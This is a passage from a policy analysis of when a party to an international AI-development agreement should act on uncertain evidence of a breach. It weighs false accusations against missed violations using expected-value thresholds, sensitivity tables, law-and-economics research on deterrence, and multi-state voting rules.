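If A can inspect first, 36% is also too low a threshold for declaring a breach immediately, because that figure compares declaring only with doing nothing. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit of inspecting first from 9 units to 6. Declaring immediately is then better than inspecting only if the chance of a breach is above 62%. Inspecting is better than doing nothing if the chance is above about 3%, so inspecting is A's best option between about 3% and 62%.

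### Which guesses matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Original value | Value that lowers the threshold | Value that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a finding leads to a strike | 10% | 2%: threshold 30% | 50%: threshold 64% |
| Chance that a false finding ends the agreement | 40% | 10%: threshold 18% | 80%: threshold 50% |
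| Extra risk of catastrophe without the agreement | 10 points | 2 points: threshold 17% | 50 points: threshold 70% |
| Chance that an ignored breach ends in catastrophe | 20% | 60%: threshold 15% | 5%: threshold 77% |
| Chance that acting on a breach works | 50% | 90%: threshold 23% | 20%: threshold 63% |

Over these ranges, the threshold depends most on the danger of the breach, followed by the danger of losing the agreement. The ranges are also guesses, but none of these changes alone brings the threshold down to 8%. The risk of a strike affects the threshold less than the attention given to war in this debate might suggest. It would matter more to someone who thought a war between nuclear powers was as bad as an AI catastrophe, though doubling the loss from war raises the threshold only to 43%.

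The calculation also leaves out the chance that a correct finding ends the agreement. An agreement that one party is secretly breaking is worth less, so losing it does less harm. But if losing it did the full 4 units of harm, *B* would fall to 5 and the threshold would be 50%.

Published estimates suggest that the extra risk without an agreement may be far more than 10 points. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 points higher if both countries race than if they first pause for a year. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious of five plans and 75% when almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, but the plans differ in more than whether there is an agreement. An agreement would not remove the danger. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of roughly 15% for the chance of total catastrophe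 under the American–Chinese agreement that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

Using Gan's 53 points and changing nothing else would raise the threshold to 71%. But someone who thinks a race is that dangerous probably also thinks a secret training program is very dangerous, which lowers the threshold. If both AI risks are four times the original guesses, so that losing the agreement adds 40 points and an ignored breach ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the threshold is 30%. If both are a fifth of the original guesses, the threshold is 64%, because war then accounts for more than half the harm of a false finding. A government that worries less about AI should therefore demand more evidence before risking war over it. As long as the ratio between the two AI risks stays the same, greater pessimism cannot lower the threshold below about 29%.

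### When a low threshold is right

A would be right to declare a breach on the 8% alarm if a finding had only a 1% chance of leading to a strike and no more than about a 7% chance of ending the agreement. The odds could be this low if a finding led to a hearing and a modest fine, and the parties had already survived several mistakes. The easiest way to justify acting on weak evidence is therefore to make a finding less destructive.

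A threshold of 0.5% requires stronger assumptions. If an ignored breach would end in catastrophe 80% of the time and acting on it would work 80% of the time, the chance of a strike would also have to be as low as 1%. The agreement would have to have only a 5% chance of ending, with just 5 percentage points of extra risk if it did. These assumptions are hard to reconcile. If one secret project is so likely to end in disaster, an open race between several such projects should be very dangerous, and losing the agreement should add far more than 5 percentage points of risk. The assumptions are consistent only if the parties would quickly agree on a replacement, or if the agreement was doing little to prevent a race.

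A should also act on weak evidence if B is plainly about to switch on a system that could escape control and an inspection could not arrive in time. A then loses its best alternative to declaring a breach, so the threshold for declaring falls back from 62% to 36%.

### Two catastrophes and no probabilities

Even if both mistakes could be catastrophic, the threshold depends on how likely each one is to cause a catastrophe. If a false finding would cause a loss of 100 units one time in a thousand, and declaring a real breach would prevent such a loss one time in ten, a breach should be declared when its probability is above about 1%. If the two likelihoods are swapped, the threshold is about 99%.

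The probabilities are mostly guesswork. Using every value in the table's threshold-lowering column gives a threshold of 0.7%, while using every value in the other column gives no threshold, because a finding would then do more harm than good even against a guilty country. A treaty could not sensibly adopt 36% as its standard based on such a calculation.

A rule for weighing evidence has to use some estimate of how likely the breach is. A could instead choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, which requires no probabilities, but that rule ignores the evidence. With the original inputs, A loses 5 units by wrongly declaring a breach and 9 by wrongly ignoring one, so under this rule it should declare a breach even if there has been no alarm. If *F* were 10 instead of 5, A could never declare a breach under the same rule, even with a signed confession.

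A better response is to average over the uncertainty. Suppose A's advisers think a false finding would probably be almost harmless, with a 90% chance that *F* is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 41. If they used the more likely value, they would set the threshold at 10%. But the average harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 units, so the threshold should be 36%. A small chance that an accusation leads to terrible harm can therefore raise the threshold a lot, even if the advisers expect the accusation to do little harm. Similarly, a small chance that a missed breach would be disastrous raises *B* and lowers the threshold.

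The advisers should be just as unsure about the 8%, which depended on a guess about how common cheating is. Other guesses give a figure as high as 48%, which is enough to declare a breach, or below 1%, which is too low to justify even an inspection, though A could still ask B a question.

The case for inspecting first is more robust than the case for any particular threshold for declaring a breach. Inspecting does little harm to an innocent country, so even large mistakes about the danger of war, collapse or the breach itself seldom change the decision to inspect at 8%. The case would be weaker if inspections exposed valuable secrets. If an inspection harmed an innocent B by a full unit instead of 0.2, the threshold for inspecting would be 10%, and A should look for a less intrusive check.

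### A reason to comply

Punishing on weak evidence can also weaken deterrence, because honest countries get punished too. A simple condition shows when that happens. Let *d* be the chance that B is punished if it is guilty, *f* the chance that it is punished if it is innocent, and *S* the size of the penalty. By cheating instead of complying, B raises its expected penalty from *f* × *S* to *d* × *S*. It therefore gains from complying only if

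(*d* − *f*) × *S* > its gain from cheating.

Suppose the penalty is 10 and the gain from cheating is 6. If A punishes 90% of guilty countries and 5% of innocent ones, cheating adds 8.5 to B's expected penalty, so B complies. If A lowers its threshold until it punishes 95% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent, cheating adds only 5.5, so B is better off cheating.

It is a standard result in the economics of law that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence, as wrongful acquittals do. Ivan Png included both errors in a 1986 model. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) explains that, in this model, convicting one more innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person, provided people care only about their average gains and losses. If people dislike risk, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more, because an innocent person has no proceeds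 of crime to offset the penalty. Rizzolli and Stanca tested this by letting volunteers steal from one another in a laboratory, with various chances of each error. Both errors encouraged theft, and punishing the innocent encouraged it more. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca kept the expected benefit of stealing constant, so the volunteers did not seem to resent unjust punishment in itself.

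Large monitoring systems make the problem worse, because every additional data center in a country is another possible source of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the 200 sites in the monitoring example belong to B and that each innocent site has a 2% chance of a false alarm every year. If A declares a breach on every alarm, B has an 87% chance of at least one finding against it in a year when all its sites are innocent, and a 99% chance when one is guilty. Cheating adds only 12 percentage points to B's risk, which raises its expected penalty by 1.2. If A waits for a fully independent second check, the chance is about 4% when B is innocent and 82% when one site is guilty, so cheating raises the expected penalty by 7.8. If B gains 6 from cheating, only the second policy gives it a reason to comply.

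More monitoring does not necessarily help either. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheater will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, B will use a hidden site, and *d* is about 30%. Extra sensors at the declared sites would produce more false alarms without catching the cheater.

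Deterrence can withstand more false findings when cheating is less tempting. In Gan's main example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If getting caught leads to a race, catching 32% of secret advances in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that could not survive one such success would need much better monitoring than deterrence requires. False findings raise the share that must be caught for deterrence to work. If an innocent country had a 5% chance of being wrongly found in breach, and that also led to a race, the other country would have to catch 35% of secret advances. If the chance were 40%, it would have to catch 59%. Deterrence can therefore work in this example even with quite a high rate of false findings, because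 a race is so much worse than cooperation for both countries.

### The harm to lawful projects

Wrongful punishment can also "chill" desirable acts, when people give up something useful because a court might mistake it for an offense. A hospital, for example, may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a malpractice suit. In *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2011) argues that the best standard of proof balances this chilling against the deterrence of harmful acts. Under an AI agreement, B might cancel a weather-forecasting center because it would look like a training run, or refuse to join the agreement at all.

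*Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, a short companion paper, gives the mathematics. If only deterrence mattered, a court should keep accepting weaker evidence as long as each step raised *d* by more than it raised *f*. The step from 90% and 5% to 95% and 40% fails that test badly, because it adds 5 points to *d* and 35 to *f*. When chilling matters too, the best standard also depends on how harmful the offense is and how often people have the chance to do something lawful that resembles it. Greater harm is a reason to accept weaker evidence, while more lawful opportunities are a reason to require stronger evidence. AI is extreme in both respects, since a breach might be catastrophic and the monitoring example had about 500 innocent sites for every guilty one.

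Kaplow also criticizes legal models that give each kind of error a fixed cost, because the costs depend on how people respond to the standard. The same criticism applies to *F* / (*F* + *B*). If A announced that it would declare a breach at 0.5%, honest countries might hide lawful projects and other countries might cheat more, so the next alarm would no longer have an 8% chance of being right. Each new false finding might also do more harm than the last, as the parties lost patience with the agreement. A should therefore use the formula to compare policies it could follow for years, as well as to decide what to do about one data center.

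Kaplow also finds two alternatives to accepting weaker evidence. A court can deter as many offenses by investigating more cases, which costs money but chills less lawful activity. It can also raise the penalty and demand stronger proof. Raising the penalty for breaching an AI agreement from 10 to 20 would reduce the gap between *d* and *f* needed to deter a country that could gain 6 by cheating from just over 60 points to just over 30. But a larger penalty would also make each false finding more harmful, so it makes sense only if A does raise its standard of proof.

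### Where the comparison with courts fails

Unlike an imprisoned thief, country B may be able to respond to punishment by attacking A or withdrawing from the agreement, so any punishment A imposed could harm A as well. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) notes that traditional legal models assume a court that commits to a policy in advance and, once the offense is over, does not care whether it convicts the innocent or the guilty. A government does care, and it may decide after a breach that punishment is too dangerous.

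In Gan's example, the only penalty for cheating is a return to the race, which carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leading country would rather let the cheat get ahead than resume racing. B could foresee this, so *S* would in effect be zero, and no amount of monitoring would deter B. In Gan's scenario, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. An AI agreement therefore needs penalties that the accuser would be willing to carry out, such as cutting off chip supplies.

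States also accuse the wrong party more easily than Png's model allows. Baliga and colleagues recount a case from 1998, when someone broke into American military computers through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in California and Israel.

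Economists disagree about how much this kind of mistake weakens deterrence. Henrik Lando has argued that it may not do so at all, because obeying the law does not protect anyone from blame for another person's crime. If B is equally likely to be blamed for a foreign customer's training run whether or not it cheats, the risk gives it no extra reason to cheat. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, likewise reject the conventional view that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally damaging. But the false findings in the data center example are different, because nobody has broken the limit and B would be accused over its own lawful work.

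Baliga and colleagues model several possible attackers and a defender who can't be sure which of them attacked. They find that deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms, or if it fails to notice some attacks that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong country. Deterrence can get worse if the defender detects more attacks whose source is hard to identify, or if it insists on too much certainty. The best policy a defender could announce in advance is to retaliate more after some signals and perhaps less after the most ambiguous ones. These results support a threshold well above zero but count against waiting for proof.

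An agreement could let several governments vote on a finding, as jurors do. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) studies a coalition of four states that must decide together whether to retaliate for an attack. It scores each voting rule by the difference between its rates of correct and mistaken retaliation, which is the same *d* − *f* that determines whether B has a reason to comply. In the simulations, requiring a majority usually did best, and letting one state decide for everyone did worst.

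Suppose each of four judges would vote against 90% of guilty countries and 30% of innocent ones. One judge deciding alone would add 6 to the expected penalty for cheating, which does not exceed a gain of 6. Four judges who err independently can add more than 6, depending on how many votes a finding needs.

| Votes needed | Guilty countries found in breach | Innocent countries found in breach | Expected penalty added by cheating |
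|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Over 99% | 76% | 2.4 |
| 2 of 4 | Over 99% | 35% | 6.5 |
| 3 of 4 | 95% | 8% | 8.6 |
| 4 of 4 | 66% | 1% | 6.5 |

Aambø concedes that real allies share intelligence and influence one another, so their mistakes would not be independent and the extra votes would help less. The accused also cannot be one of the judges. With a veto like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, *d* and *f* would both be close to zero for the United States and China, so even an enormous penalty would deter neither.
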